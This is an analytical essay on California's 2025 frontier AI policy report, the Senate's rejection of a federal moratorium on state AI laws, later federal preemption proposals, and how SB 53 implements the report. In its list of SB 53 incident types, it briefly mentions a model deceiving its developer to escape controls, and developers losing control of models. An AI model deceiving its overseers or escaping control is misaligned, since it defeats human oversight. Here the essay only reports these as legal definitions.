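# California's frontier AI report, the 2025 fight over federal preemption, and the state bills that followed

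## The California report and its view of state and federal roles

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, sets out principles that California officials could use in writing laws for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Governor Gavin Newsom had asked for the report, which was published on 17 June 2025. Congress was then debating a moratorium that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. The Senate rejected the moratorium two weeks later. Because of this timing, a fairly academic report became part of a dispute over preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law.

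The report grew out of the veto of SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that the California legislature passed in 2024. The bill covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ floating point operations (FLOP, a count of the computation used) and cost more than $100 million. Developers would have had to test these models for specific dangers and keep the ability to shut them down completely. They would also have faced liability for the gravest harms. *California Governor's Report Sidesteps AI Liability* (Stein and Harris, 2025) describes those harms as mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage.

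Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he agreed that California needed safety protocols but wanted them to rest on "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities" (quoted in Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). He was open to the state acting alone, writing that "a California-only approach may well be warranted ..." (quoted in Stein and Harris).

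For evidence, he turned to Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes, who heads the computing college at UC Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who runs the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. Their report did not argue against regulation, though supporters of SB 1047 had some reason to expect that it would, because Li had lobbied against the bill, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. The three co-leads and their colleagues called themselves the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models (2024), and in December 2024 they promised a final report by the following summer. The draft appeared on 18 March 2025 and drew more than 60 submissions, at least a quarter each from academia, industry and civil society. Wiener praised the draft to Khari Johnson of CalMatters and said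 his office was considering which recommendations to put into SB 53, his new and smaller bill.

### Trust but verify

The working group calls its approach "trust but verify". Developers know more about their models than anyone else, so the state should draw on their knowledge without having to take their word for it. A law based on this approach would require companies to publish certain information. It would also protect people inside and outside the company who can check whether that information is true.

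The argument for compulsory publication starts from how little companies disclosed. Bommasani and colleagues cite the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard of 14 major developers on which Bommasani himself was a lead author. Developers scored 34% on average for transparency about training data, 31% for how they reduce risks, and 15% for their models' impact after release. The overall average was higher, at 58 out of 100 in May 2024, up from 37 in October 2023, according to figures that the civil liberties group Center for Democracy & Technology, or CDT (2025), cited in its comments on the draft. The average then fell to 40 in the index's 2025 edition, which undercut any argument from the earlier rise that companies were opening up without a law, though the researchers had also changed some of the indicators and the set of companies.

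The working group wants more disclosure on five subjects: where training data comes from, how a developer assesses and reduces risks, how it guards its model weights against theft, what testing it did before release, and how people use the model afterwards. For example, if outsiders tested a model, the group wants the public to know how much time and access they had and whether the developer paid them.

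The standard objections to disclosure are that it gives away trade secrets, helps attackers, and compels companies to speak, which raises a First Amendment problem. Bommasani and colleagues reply that the industry is so opaque that it could reveal a good deal more with little or no harm of these kinds. This is plausible for facts that companies already record for their own use, but less so for risk assessments. The working group notes that courts are more likely to uphold a disclosure rule when the information is "purely factual and uncontroversial", and a company's judgment of how likely its model is to help someone build a weapon is not obviously factual or uncontroversial.

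Whistleblowers matter because a company can break its own safety policy without breaking any law. Many existing protections cover only reports of illegal conduct, so an employee who revealed that a company had skipped a promised safety test might have no protection. The working group suggests that legislators consider covering good-faith reports of risk more broadly, and asks whether protections should extend to contractors. It does not address how the state would enforce these protections or how they would interact with non-disclosure agreements.

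Companies' terms of service often prohibit safety research, so an outside researcher who finds a flaw risks a ban or a lawsuit. The report proposes a safe harbor, which would give good-faith testing legal protection like that of security researchers in other fields. More than 350 researchers and advocates had signed a letter asking for one in March 2024. CDT approved of the proposal but noted that the draft did not address independent assessment before a model's release, and a safe harbor does little for evaluators who get access only when the public does.

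The report next recommends incident reporting, which it calls adverse event reporting. Developers would have to tell a government body about specified safety failures, and users could do so voluntarily. Bommasani and colleagues borrow the idea from aviation, medicine and cybersecurity. They would begin with a tightly defined set of harms, because broader systems have sometimes been overwhelmed with reports, and the agency in charge would widen the definition as it learned more. California legislators have similarly amended the state's data breach law several times to cover new kinds of information. The working group concedes that reporting systems need staff and money, and that even mandatory ones elsewhere suffer from under-reporting.

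The working group sorts thresholds, the measured quantities that determine whom a law covers, into four kinds: the size of the developer, the money or computation used to build the model, the model's measured capabilities, and its impact once people use it. Its default advice is to choose the quantity that fits the law's purpose. For example, a legislature that wants to spare start-ups can exempt firms by revenue or headcount, while one that worries about cyberattacks can look at how well a model finds software vulnerabilities.

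A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, but can measure capabilities only once the model exists and impact only once it is in use. A rule about handling training data is of little use if the developer learns after release that it applied. The working group would therefore keep compute as an easy first filter. It would not use compute alone, since algorithms keep getting more efficient, developers now use more computation to run models as well as to train them, and compute doesn't measure how many people depend on a model. Officials should be able to replace whatever metric is chosen, as well as adjust its threshold.

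The advice on company size is harder to follow. Bommasani and colleagues suggest headcount and revenue as sensible ways to protect start-ups, but then call generic developer-level thresholds "generally undesirable", because a small firm such as China's DeepSeek can build a hugely influential model while a giant in another industry may only be experimenting. Both points are fair, but legislators could cite the report either for or against a revenue test.

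### Room for Congress

The passage on state and federal roles is about a page long and begins with what states had already done. Legislators across most of the country introduced hundreds of AI bills in 2024, Utah required chatbots in many settings to identify themselves, and Illinois and New York were considering bills on frontier developers' safety protocols. Bommasani and colleagues conclude from this that states "can pioneer novel policies while working toward harmonization across jurisdictions". Harmonization here means deliberately aligning rules so that the same compliance work satisfies several governments. The aim is to avoid a patchwork, in which a company must meet differing state rules at the same time.

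The California Report on Frontier AI Policy says that well-made state policy can "maintain critical pathways for federal action that provide a comparable degree of protection".

The working group does not specify whether federal law should set a floor, which states may exceed, or a ceiling, which bars stricter state rules. On a natural reading of "comparable", a federal law could replace state law if it protected people about as well. A high enough ceiling would meet that test, but a ban on state enforcement with no federal standard would not. The working group also does not specify who would judge whether a federal rule is comparable, which may be the most important question for a company facing both sets of rules. State legislatures have since addressed comparability in their statutes. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* describes laws in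 California, New York and Illinois that let developers meet certain state duties by complying with federal standards that are substantially equivalent or stricter.

Scott Singer, one of the two lead writers, was more direct on the day of publication, telling The Verge's Hayden Field that the policy conversation had "completely shifted on the federal level" since the draft. He argued that California could help lead a "harmonization effort" in which states adopted sensible policies that already had broad support nationwide. Field (2025) contrasted this with the jumble of state laws that the moratorium's supporters predicted, in *California is trying to regulate its AI giants*.

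Singer's picture is possible, but it depends on states choosing to copy one another. The working group proposes no model statute and no interstate body to draft one. Pioneering also conflicts with harmonizing, since the first state to try a policy is out of step until others follow. California is more likely than most states to be followed, given its size and the number of developers based there. The working group's most concrete suggestion for cooperation is that states could use the technical infrastructure and expertise of federal AI institutions to run standardized risk evaluations, instead of each building its own.

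### The tobacco comparison

The working group uses cigarettes as a historical example of federal law blocking stronger state rules. Researchers linked smoking to lung cancer in the 1950s, and the US Surgeon General did so formally in 1964. The first federal rule, in 1966, required one line on each pack warning that smoking may be hazardous. Cigarette companies, whose own research had confirmed the danger, lobbied for that single line and against anything stronger, including a South Dakota bill that would have put a skull and crossbones on the pack. Bommasani and colleagues write that more assertive state efforts "were preempted by weaker federal regulation". Much of the companies' evidence became public only through litigation, which ended in a 1998 settlement with 52 state and territory attorneys general, estimated to cost $200 billion to $240 billion over 25 years.

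The claim about preemption is correct, but the chapter does little to support it. Its only example of a state measure is the South Dakota bill, which was a proposal, and its account of that bill is about lobbying. The Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act of 1965, which created the warning, is better evidence. It imposed ceiling preemption with a weak federal standard, barring states from requiring any other health statement on cigarette packs.

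The working group is cautious about applying the tobacco comparison to AI. It says that it does not mean to suggest that AI companies share the motives of tobacco companies, and it points out that many AI companies have called for transparency and published safety frameworks, which describe how they assess and reduce severe risks. Some people who commented on the draft made the same point more strongly, arguing that AI developers are more cooperative than cigarette makers ever were because they release safety reports and invite outside testing. CDT argued in its comments that voluntary commitments last only as long as the incentives behind them, and that by April 2025 some companies had already begun to disclose less.

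A more serious difference is in the evidence. By 1964 the harm from smoking was established, so a weak federal label understated what people knew. Experts still disagree about whether the worst harms from frontier AI are months or decades away, or will come at all. Nobody can say how strong a federal AI rule should be, which makes it harder to call one too weak.

Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that a government can largely confine tobacco rules to its own market, while computing crosses borders. They present this as an added difficulty for governance, but it also bears on who should govern. A skull-and-crossbones label required by South Dakota would have changed only the cigarette packs sold there, whereas a California rule on how a company tests its flagship model changes that model for everyone. This is one reason people who favor a single national rule think the matter belongs to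 Congress.

The working group's other examples do not all favor the states. Building codes more or less do, but the federal government required seat belts in all new cars in 1968, over the auto industry's opposition. Some commenters complained that the chapter generally described policy successes rather than failures, and suggested other cases. A state rule that backfired would have been a useful case to include.

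I think that would still leave something of the comparison standing.

If a weak federal law blocks stronger state laws, it locks in a policy shaped by what was known and how much influence lobbyists had when it passed. This is true whether or not AI companies behave like tobacco companies, but it is not an argument against a strong federal law.

### From the draft to the governor's press release

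The tobacco comparison predates the fight over the moratorium. The policy group Fathom described the March draft's case studies of consumer products, energy and the internet in its comments, and another response, *California's AI Working Group Report is good*, explicitly endorsed the tobacco analogy.

The report's discussion of the federal government grew between March and June. In a list of changes at the end of the final version, Bommasani and colleagues report that they expanded the introduction's discussion of how state policy relates to policy elsewhere, "especially the federal government", and added state-federal dynamics to several case studies. The changes are listed by topic, without a comparison of the old and new wording, but the sentence about weaker federal tobacco rules and the passage about pathways for federal action both fit the description.

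Other additions bear more directly on legislation. The working group addressed the First Amendment problem, as CDT had asked, and added whistleblower protection for people who are not employees. It put more emphasis on starting incident reporting with a narrow definition and criticized compute-only thresholds more strongly. It also added several paragraphs of new evidence on risk, including Anthropic's decision in May 2025 to put stronger safeguards on its Claude Opus 4 model because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

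The body of the report never mentions the moratorium. It comes closest when it notes that some comments had arrived before "recent developments at the federal level". The report also says it takes no side on any specific bill or rule, and CalMatters had already noted this neutrality in the draft.

The governor's office was more outspoken, though not at first. Its March announcement, *California strengthens its position as the global AI leader* (2025), presented the draft as a sign of the state's leadership and did not mention the federal government. The June announcement, *As Trump moves to decimate state AI laws* (2025), contrasted the final report with the moratorium, starting in the headline, and Newsom accused Donald Trump of "dismantling laws protecting public safety". The laws his office listed as under threat were California's bans on AI-generated child pornography, deepfake pornography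 and robocall scams against the elderly. None of them regulates the development of frontier models, and the working group had expressly declined to cover the full range of ways people can misuse AI.

Stein and Harris saw an irony in the governor's defense of state AI laws against a federal freeze, because by their account he had, intentionally or not, held up the most meaningful of California's own for at least two years. Harris had reviewed the draft, but he and Stein faulted the final report for giving no substantive consideration to liability, which was central to SB 1047. They compared convening an expert group to the delaying tactics of tobacco and oil companies. That comparison is harsh, since the group delivered on schedule and favored new disclosure rules. Their point about timing is stronger. The report arrived more than halfway through the legislative year with no guidance on liability,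 so they expected serious work on the issue to stall until at least 2026.

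## The federal moratorium on state AI laws and the arguments over it

The moratorium that Newsom attacked in June 2025 began as one clause in a 1,038-page budget bill. Republicans were moving the bill through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget measure by simple majority. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the clause on 13 May, and the full House passed the bill 215 to 214 on 22 May. Senators rewrote the clause several times in June before they removed it.

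### The House clause

Section 43201 would have given the Commerce Department $500 million to modernize federal computer systems with commercial AI. It also would have barred state and local governments, for ten years, from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. The advocacy group Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress' proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025) reproduces the full text. States could still have passed such laws, but Senator Maria Cantwell, in *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*, doubted that they would if they could not enforce them.

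The moratorium's definition of an automated decision system went well beyond AI to include any process based on statistical modeling or data analytics that produces a score, classification or recommendation to "materially influence or replace human decision making". Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, thought the definition might stop states from overseeing insurance algorithms and utility rate models.

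The clause had two exceptions. To qualify for the first, a law had to meet three conditions:

- Its primary purpose and effect had to be to make AI easier to deploy, for example by removing legal obstacles or simplifying permits.
- It could not impose a substantive requirement, such as one on design, documentation or liability, unless federal law imposed that requirement or a generally applicable law imposed it equally on comparable non-AI systems.
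- Any fee had to be reasonable, based on cost, and the same for comparable non-AI systems.

The second exception covered any provision that carried a criminal penalty. House Republicans added it shortly before the floor vote, and a committee spokesperson told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that it would protect enforcement against child sexual abuse material.

Supporters said that consumer protection law would survive. R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* based this on the language about generally applicable laws, and Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, told a House hearing that states would be free to enforce laws that did not target AI. But the exception's three conditions are joined by "and," which literally means that a law must meet all of them. A general law against deceptive practices fails the first, because no legislature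 passed it to help companies deploy AI. Supporters could still have been right, because a court might decide that such a law doesn't regulate AI and so needs no exception.

Three of the California working group's ideas show how the clause would have worked in practice.

The moratorium would almost certainly have made a duty to publish a safety framework unenforceable. Such a duty is a documentation requirement for AI models, it doesn't exist to speed up deployment, and no federal law imposed the same duty. A state could have avoided the moratorium only through its criminal exception, by making it a crime not to publish. The exception would, oddly, have let a state prosecute a developer for an offense that it could not punish with a civil fine.

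Mandatory incident reporting would have failed for the same reasons if the duty fell on AI developers. A broader law that treated AI and comparable software alike would have had a better chance, but only on the supporters' reading of the exceptions. The voluntary part of the working group's scheme, in which users report failures, would probably have survived because it requires nothing of developers.

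A whistleblower law covering all employers would probably have survived too, because it regulates how employers treat their staff. A law protecting only frontier developers' employees would have been at more risk, since a company could argue that the law singles out AI. California could therefore have protected an engineer who revealed that her company had skipped a promised safety test, even though the state could not have required the company to publish its testing commitments.

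### The broadband money

The House clause was unlikely to survive in the Senate because of the Byrd rule, which keeps provisions out of a reconciliation bill if they have no effect on the budget or only an incidental one. Waiving the rule takes 60 votes, and Republicans held 53 seats. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, tried to satisfy the rule by tying the moratorium to federal spending. His text of 5 June required states to comply with the moratorium to receive money from BEAD, the $42.45 billion federal broadband grant program.

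A revision on 25 June renamed the moratorium a "temporary pause" and added $500 million in new funding. The parliamentarian, who advises the Senate on its rules, accepted this version. A day later, Bloomberg reported that the parliamentarian had told Cruz the revision might break the rules after all, according to *The Senate's AI Pause May Take Billions in State Broadband Funds Hostage* by the liberal think tank Center for American Progress (2025).

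By then senators were arguing over how much money was at stake. Cruz said the condition applied only to states that sought part of the new $500 million. Cantwell, in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*, said it applied to the whole $42.45 billion. A state could fairly easily turn down a share of the $500 million, but few could afford to lose their entire broadband grant.

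Cantwell relied on a subsection that barred noncompliant states from receiving money made available under "this section," which she read as the whole BEAD statute. The Commerce Department had already committed money to the states, but the states had not yet committed any to the companies that would build the networks, so she argued that the condition would apply when they did. Her example was Utah, which had a $317 million allocation and a chatbot disclosure law. By her account, Utah would have had to certify that it complied with the moratorium even if it wanted none of the new money.

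In *The AI Moratorium*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Bullock and Arnold (2025) disagreed with part of this. They thought the subsection covered only new funding. However, a separate amendment let the Commerce Department take back "grant funds" from a state that broke the moratorium, without limiting which funds. A state that accepted any of the new money and later broke the moratorium, even by accident, could therefore have lost its whole grant.

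On their reading, the moratorium did not directly bind a state that took no new money. But the department could already withdraw old grants for other reasons, such as poor performance, and if it then awarded the money again, the moratorium would apply to the state that received it. This fits the text better than Cantwell's account, because the moratorium covered only states that received commitments on or after the date of enactment. Her point about certification still had some merit, because a state outside the moratorium could certify its compliance, but the Center for American Progress warned that the department might reject the certificate and hold up the money.

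The same think tank concluded that a new text on 27 June fixed nearly all of these problems. Arnold and Bullock (2025) wrote in *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium* that the problems they had identified were still relevant to the 30 June version. No court ever had to decide the matter. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department would have run the program, wrote that the bill "ends the chaos of 50 different state laws". His statement did little to support Cruz's account, because an optional $500 million program could do that only if every state opted in.

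Bullock and Arnold also thought companies could probably have enforced the moratorium themselves. Courts had allowed private suits under similar wording in the Airline Deregulation Act, so an AI company could have asked a court to block a state law even if the Commerce Department had been lenient.

### The compromise and the vote

Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had opposed the moratorium since May. Her state had passed the ELVIS Act, which protects performers against imitations of their voices, including by AI. On 29 June she and Cruz agreed to shorten the moratorium to five years and to exempt laws on child sexual abuse material, children's online safety, and people's names, voices and likenesses. These laws would be exempt only if they did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI.

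That condition probably defeated the exemption's purpose. Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, a follow-up published the same evening, pointed out that the ELVIS Act falls almost entirely on AI companies, so it burdens AI disproportionately more or less by design. The free-market R Street Institute replied in *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* that the compromise only listed some examples of laws covered by a broad exemption for general laws, which also included civil rights law and product recalls. This was a reasonable reading of what the drafters intended, but a company fighting a state law in court would have relied on the wording. Andrews reports in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through* that CDT warned the burden test could produce a flood of lawsuits and a new kind of patchwork.

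Blackburn abandoned the deal within a day and joined Cantwell in an amendment to strike the whole provision. The Senate adopted it 99 to 1 early on 1 July, during a 27-hour session of amendment votes. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote against it, and Cruz voted to remove his own proposal. Trump signed the budget bill without the moratorium on 4 July.

The Republicans who objected did so mainly because they thought their own states had good AI laws and did not want to put popular internet grants at risk, according to Axios (2025). They also had political cover, since 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general opposed the provision, and 520 state legislators (260 Republicans and 259 Democrats) signed a joint letter against it. In the House, Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia was among the members who said they would not support a final bill containing the moratorium.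 The first version of the bill had passed the House by a single vote.

The margin makes opposition to preemption look stronger than it was, because a senator could vote to strike this moratorium and still want a federal law that overrode the states. Andrews counted only four Republican senators who had spoken out against the moratorium from the start of the Senate debate. Once the compromise collapsed, senators had little reason to keep defending it. *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down* quotes Cruz's acknowledgment, reported by The Hill, that many of his colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter".

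There is no evidence that any senator cited the California report. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* mentions a roundtable on 18 June, the day after the report came out, at which Cantwell and Blackburn met the attorneys general of Washington and Tennessee, but it does not mention the report. Press accounts of what Blackburn and Cruz said on the floor do not mention it either. Someone may have brought it up during the long debate, but the arguments that reached the public were about children, musicians, deepfakes and broadband, which are not the report's main subjects.

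### The case for making states wait

Supporters of the moratorium argued that AI is an interstate market, that state laws impose heavy costs on it, and that Congress will write a national rule. They concluded that states should hold off until then.

Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, made the interstate argument to Fortune (2025): "You can't have a patchwork of 50 states." Sean Heather of the US Chamber of Commerce told a House hearing that Europe would never let its member states regulate AI on their own. His comparison gives the moratorium little support, because the European Union had already passed an AI law, whereas the House clause included no federal rule to replace the state ones.

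Many of the laws at risk also had little to do with a national market. Cantwell's list includes rules on how state agencies buy and use AI, on algorithms that set local rents, and on deepfakes of candidates in state elections. Moreno's argument is much stronger for frontier models, since a state rule on testing changes the model for everyone.

Arguments that state laws were costly often relied on a count of bills. The Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation would be blocked by House-passed Trump agenda bill provision*, for example, put the total at about 1,000 AI bills "enacted or pending" in states and localities. That total is very weak evidence about frontier rules, because it combines laws with proposals, many of which never pass, and counts a bill about deepfakes the same as one about model testing. None of the enacted laws on Cantwell's list requires a developer to publish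 a safety framework or report safety incidents. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, the best-known bills of that kind, were not yet law.

Supporters could fairly reply that even a few laws can be expensive. Colorado's law requires developers and deployers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, and a single strict state could change a product sold nationwide. But the total number of bills doesn't help settle this argument, which is about what particular laws require. The cost of a patchwork also depends on how much the laws differ. Cantwell lists 17 states that let consumers opt out of automated profiling, and a company can comply with 17 similar rules more cheaply than with a few conflicting ones.

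Obernolte was concerned about small companies, which can't afford a legal team for every state. This is a good reason to worry about rules for everyday uses of AI, such as hiring software. It is a weaker argument against frontier rules, because a legislature can use a revenue or compute threshold to exempt small firms.

The prediction that Congress would act was the weakest part of the case for the moratorium. Blackburn told the Senate that "this body has proven it cannot legislate on emerging technology", and she cited Congress's failure to pass laws on online privacy and protection against digital replicas. Congress had just passed the Take It Down Act, which requires platforms to remove sexual images published without consent, including AI-generated ones. But that law was narrow and had support from both parties.

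Obernolte replied that the states were partly responsible for Congress's failure. State legislators feel "a creative ownership over their frameworks", he said, and had resisted a federal privacy law to protect their own. On this view, every new state AI law creates another group with a reason to oppose a national one. But state laws could just as easily build support for a national law, because companies that want relief from a patchwork have a reason to accept federal rules in exchange. A moratorium would have given them that relief without requiring them to accept federal rules.

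Even someone who accepted all of this could oppose the moratorium, because it would stop states from enforcing their protections before Congress had passed its own. Blackburn made this objection in May. Heather answered that legislators should not rush and needed a "time out" to get the rules right. The House clause was a poor way to provide one, because it set no deadline for Congress and would have run for ten years even if Congress did nothing. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argued that people are harmed while legislators wait, and pointed to a 14-year-old boy in Florida who died by suicide after using a Character.AI chatbot.

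### Preemption since the vote

By November 2025, House Republican leaders were considering adding preemption to the annual defense bill, according to the Center for American Progress in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*. In December, Trump turned to the courts instead. His Executive Order 14365 told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with federal policy, and told the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state laws by 11 March 2026. The Justice Department created the task force in January with a memo, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), which repeats the argument about "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes".

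The order sets no standard for developers and cannot displace a state law by itself. JD Supra's *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* explains that the Commerce Department must refer a law, the Justice Department must sue, and a court must grant an injunction.

Colorado appears to have been the Justice Department's first target. In April 2026 the department joined a lawsuit by the AI company xAI against the state's algorithmic discrimination law, which was due to take effect on 30 June. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg (2026), the department argued that the law violates the Equal Protection Clause by compelling discrimination based on race, sex and other characteristics. That argument would be hard to use against a law that requires developers to publish safety frameworks. No federal suit under the order against California's frontier AI law has come to light.

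On 4 June 2026, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill called the Great American AI Act. Trahan had attacked the 2025 moratorium as "blanket immunity" for tech companies. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, the draft would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". It would also require audits of the leading developers twice a year.

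This is ceiling preemption with a time limit. It addresses two of the main objections to the 2025 clause by adding federal duties and leaving states more room to regulate how people use AI. The narrower wording does little to protect state frontier rules, however, because laws requiring safety frameworks and similar duties are the most likely to count as targeting development. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), and a safety group told Roll Call, in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026) reports that in July, House members introduced the FRONTIER Act, a stand-alone bill drawn from the draft that proposes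 audits and transparency reports for frontier developers.

The Senate's plan would give the federal government more power. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that Cruz, Majority Leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill requiring developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Under the bill, the government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court.

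The bill would also override state AI laws, so states could not set stricter rules, but it would be much stricter than the House draft if it keeps the power to block releases. The California working group never proposed such a power. As of mid-September 2026, the senators had not published a text or agreed on how much power the government should have or who should run the safety tests. Until they do, nobody can tell which state laws the bill would displace or whether its protections would be comparable to theirs.

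## How the report's recommendations compare with California's SB 53

Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, while Congress was still arguing over whether states could enforce AI laws. The moratorium would have blocked laws of this kind. SB 53 took effect at the start of 2026, and its supporters often describe it as the California report turned into law.

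That description could mean that legislators cited the report, that the law contains what the report recommended, or that the law would have been different without the report. Citations are weak evidence of influence, because a politician can cite a report to defend something he already wanted. Similarities between the texts are stronger evidence, but the report and the law could be similar because both drew on the same older ideas. Only the third claim is about influence, and testing it means guessing what would have happened if Newsom had never convened the working group.

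### Who cited the report

The California Legislature credits the working group with "sound principles for policy in artificial intelligence" in the findings that open *SB 53* (2025). Other findings repeat the report's key principles almost word for word without attribution. Bommasani and colleagues name whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information sharing as key instruments of transparency, but the legislature's version of that sentence omits third-party evaluations.

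The dates fit the claim that the bill drew on the report. When the Senate passed SB 53 37–0, it covered only whistleblowers and CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster. Wiener added safety frameworks, model reports and incident reporting in amendments dated 8 July 2025, three weeks after the final report (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025). He said he was building on "the Working Group Report's recommendations" in a statement quoted by American Bazaar. Encode AI (2025), an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, announced that the amendments would codify those recommendations.

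Wiener was more measured after the bill changed again in September. He told a committee that he had incorporated "aspects of" the report, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). Legislative staff did not similarly adjust their description. In July, Bennett (2025) wrote in *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* that the bill sought to implement the report's recommendations. The September floor analysis, the California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading* (2025), makes the same claim, although amendments had by then removed several provisions that Bennett had traced to the report.

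Newsom's signing message refers to oversight of the "use, assessment, and governance" of advanced AI, as quoted in Data Privacy and Security Insider's *AI at the Frontier* (2025). The same phrase appears in the report's summary. He also called the law a blueprint for other states, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and the working group had hoped California would provide one. These similarities suggest his staff had read the report, but they don't suggest that it changed his mind.

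The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, which opposed SB 53, also quoted the report at length to argue for different thresholds and less disclosure.

### What the law adopted

The table compares the report's main recommendations with the enacted text.

| Subject | California report | SB 53 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks | Developers publish how they assess and reduce risks and protect model weights | Large developers must publish a framework, follow it and review it every year | Adopted |
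| Reports on each model | Developers disclose testing before release, including outsiders' access and independence | Large developers summarize their risk assessments; smaller frontier developers publish basic facts | Weakened |
| Training data and use after release | Developers or distributors disclose more about both | No new duty | Left out |
| Whistleblowers | Legislators consider protecting good-faith reports of risk, and covering contractors | New protections for employees who manage severe risks, but not for contractors | Weakened |
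| Incident reporting | Developers must report and users may; the definition starts narrow and the agency can widen it | Developers report to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk; the public may also report | Adopted, except for the power to widen the definition |
| Protection for outside evaluators | A legal safe harbor for good-faith research | None | Left out |
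| Third-party assessment | Independent evaluation is essential | Large developers explain how they use third parties | Weakened |
| Thresholds | Fit the purpose; avoid compute alone and ordinary company-size measures | A compute test for all duties, plus a revenue test for the heavier ones | Adopted in part |
| Updating thresholds | Officials can change both the numbers and the metrics | The Department of Technology recommends changes every year from 2027 | Weakened |

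SB 53's strongest provision requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. Bommasani and colleagues had asked for incentives that would make developers keep their safety promises, and under the law a large developer that breaks its own framework can owe up to $1 million per violation.

This duty also closes much of the gap that the working group found in whistleblower law. A large developer that skips a safety test promised in its framework now breaks state law, so California's older protections for employees who report illegal conduct should apply. SB 53 expressly preserves those protections for all employees. Its new protections extend to reports of a "specific and substantial danger" when nobody has broken a law, but they cover only staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents.

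SB 53's provisions on outside evaluators were weakened before it became law. The July draft would have barred developers from using contracts to silence firms that assessed catastrophic risk for them. It would also have made developers disclose how long outside testers had access to a model, whether they were independent, and what limits the developer had placed on them. These disclosures were close to the working group's own list. The enacted law drops the protection against silencing and requires only a summary of "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved".

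In July the Assembly privacy committee also added a requirement for annual audits from 2030, to check whether each company was following its own protocol. Bennett presented the audits as one of the working group's recommendations, but the report's section on outside assessment is about researchers testing models and doesn't call for compulsory audits. The September amendments removed the requirement, so on this point the final bill is arguably closer to what the working group wrote, though further from its aim of verifying what companies claim.

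For incident reporting, legislators took the advice to start narrow and narrowed it further. The law covers four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to model weights, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to escape controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

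Under SB 53, a risk is catastrophic if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The bill's July draft also counted any theft of model weights, and any loss of control that damaged property or financial interests. Bommasani and colleagues had given harm to life, physical property or financial interests as an example of what a reporting system could cover.

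SB 53's narrow definition of an incident may matter less than the fact that the Office of Emergency Services can't widen it. The working group's advice to start small assumed that the agency in charge could adjust later. The Department of Technology's yearly review covers which models and developers the law applies to, not what counts as an incident.

SB 53 covers risks that arise before release, as the working group had urged. Large developers must assess the dangers of using their own models internally and send summaries to the Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. The law keeps those assessments confidential, although the July draft would have made them public.

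SB 53 addresses the working group's aim of harmonization in two ways. The Office of Emergency Services may let developers meet an equivalent or stricter federal standard instead of the state's, but only for incident reporting. The law also overrides any city or county rule adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. California thus preempted local rules while its governor was criticizing federal preemption, but unlike the moratorium's sponsors, it put its own rules in place.

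### The compute and revenue tests

SB 53 defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

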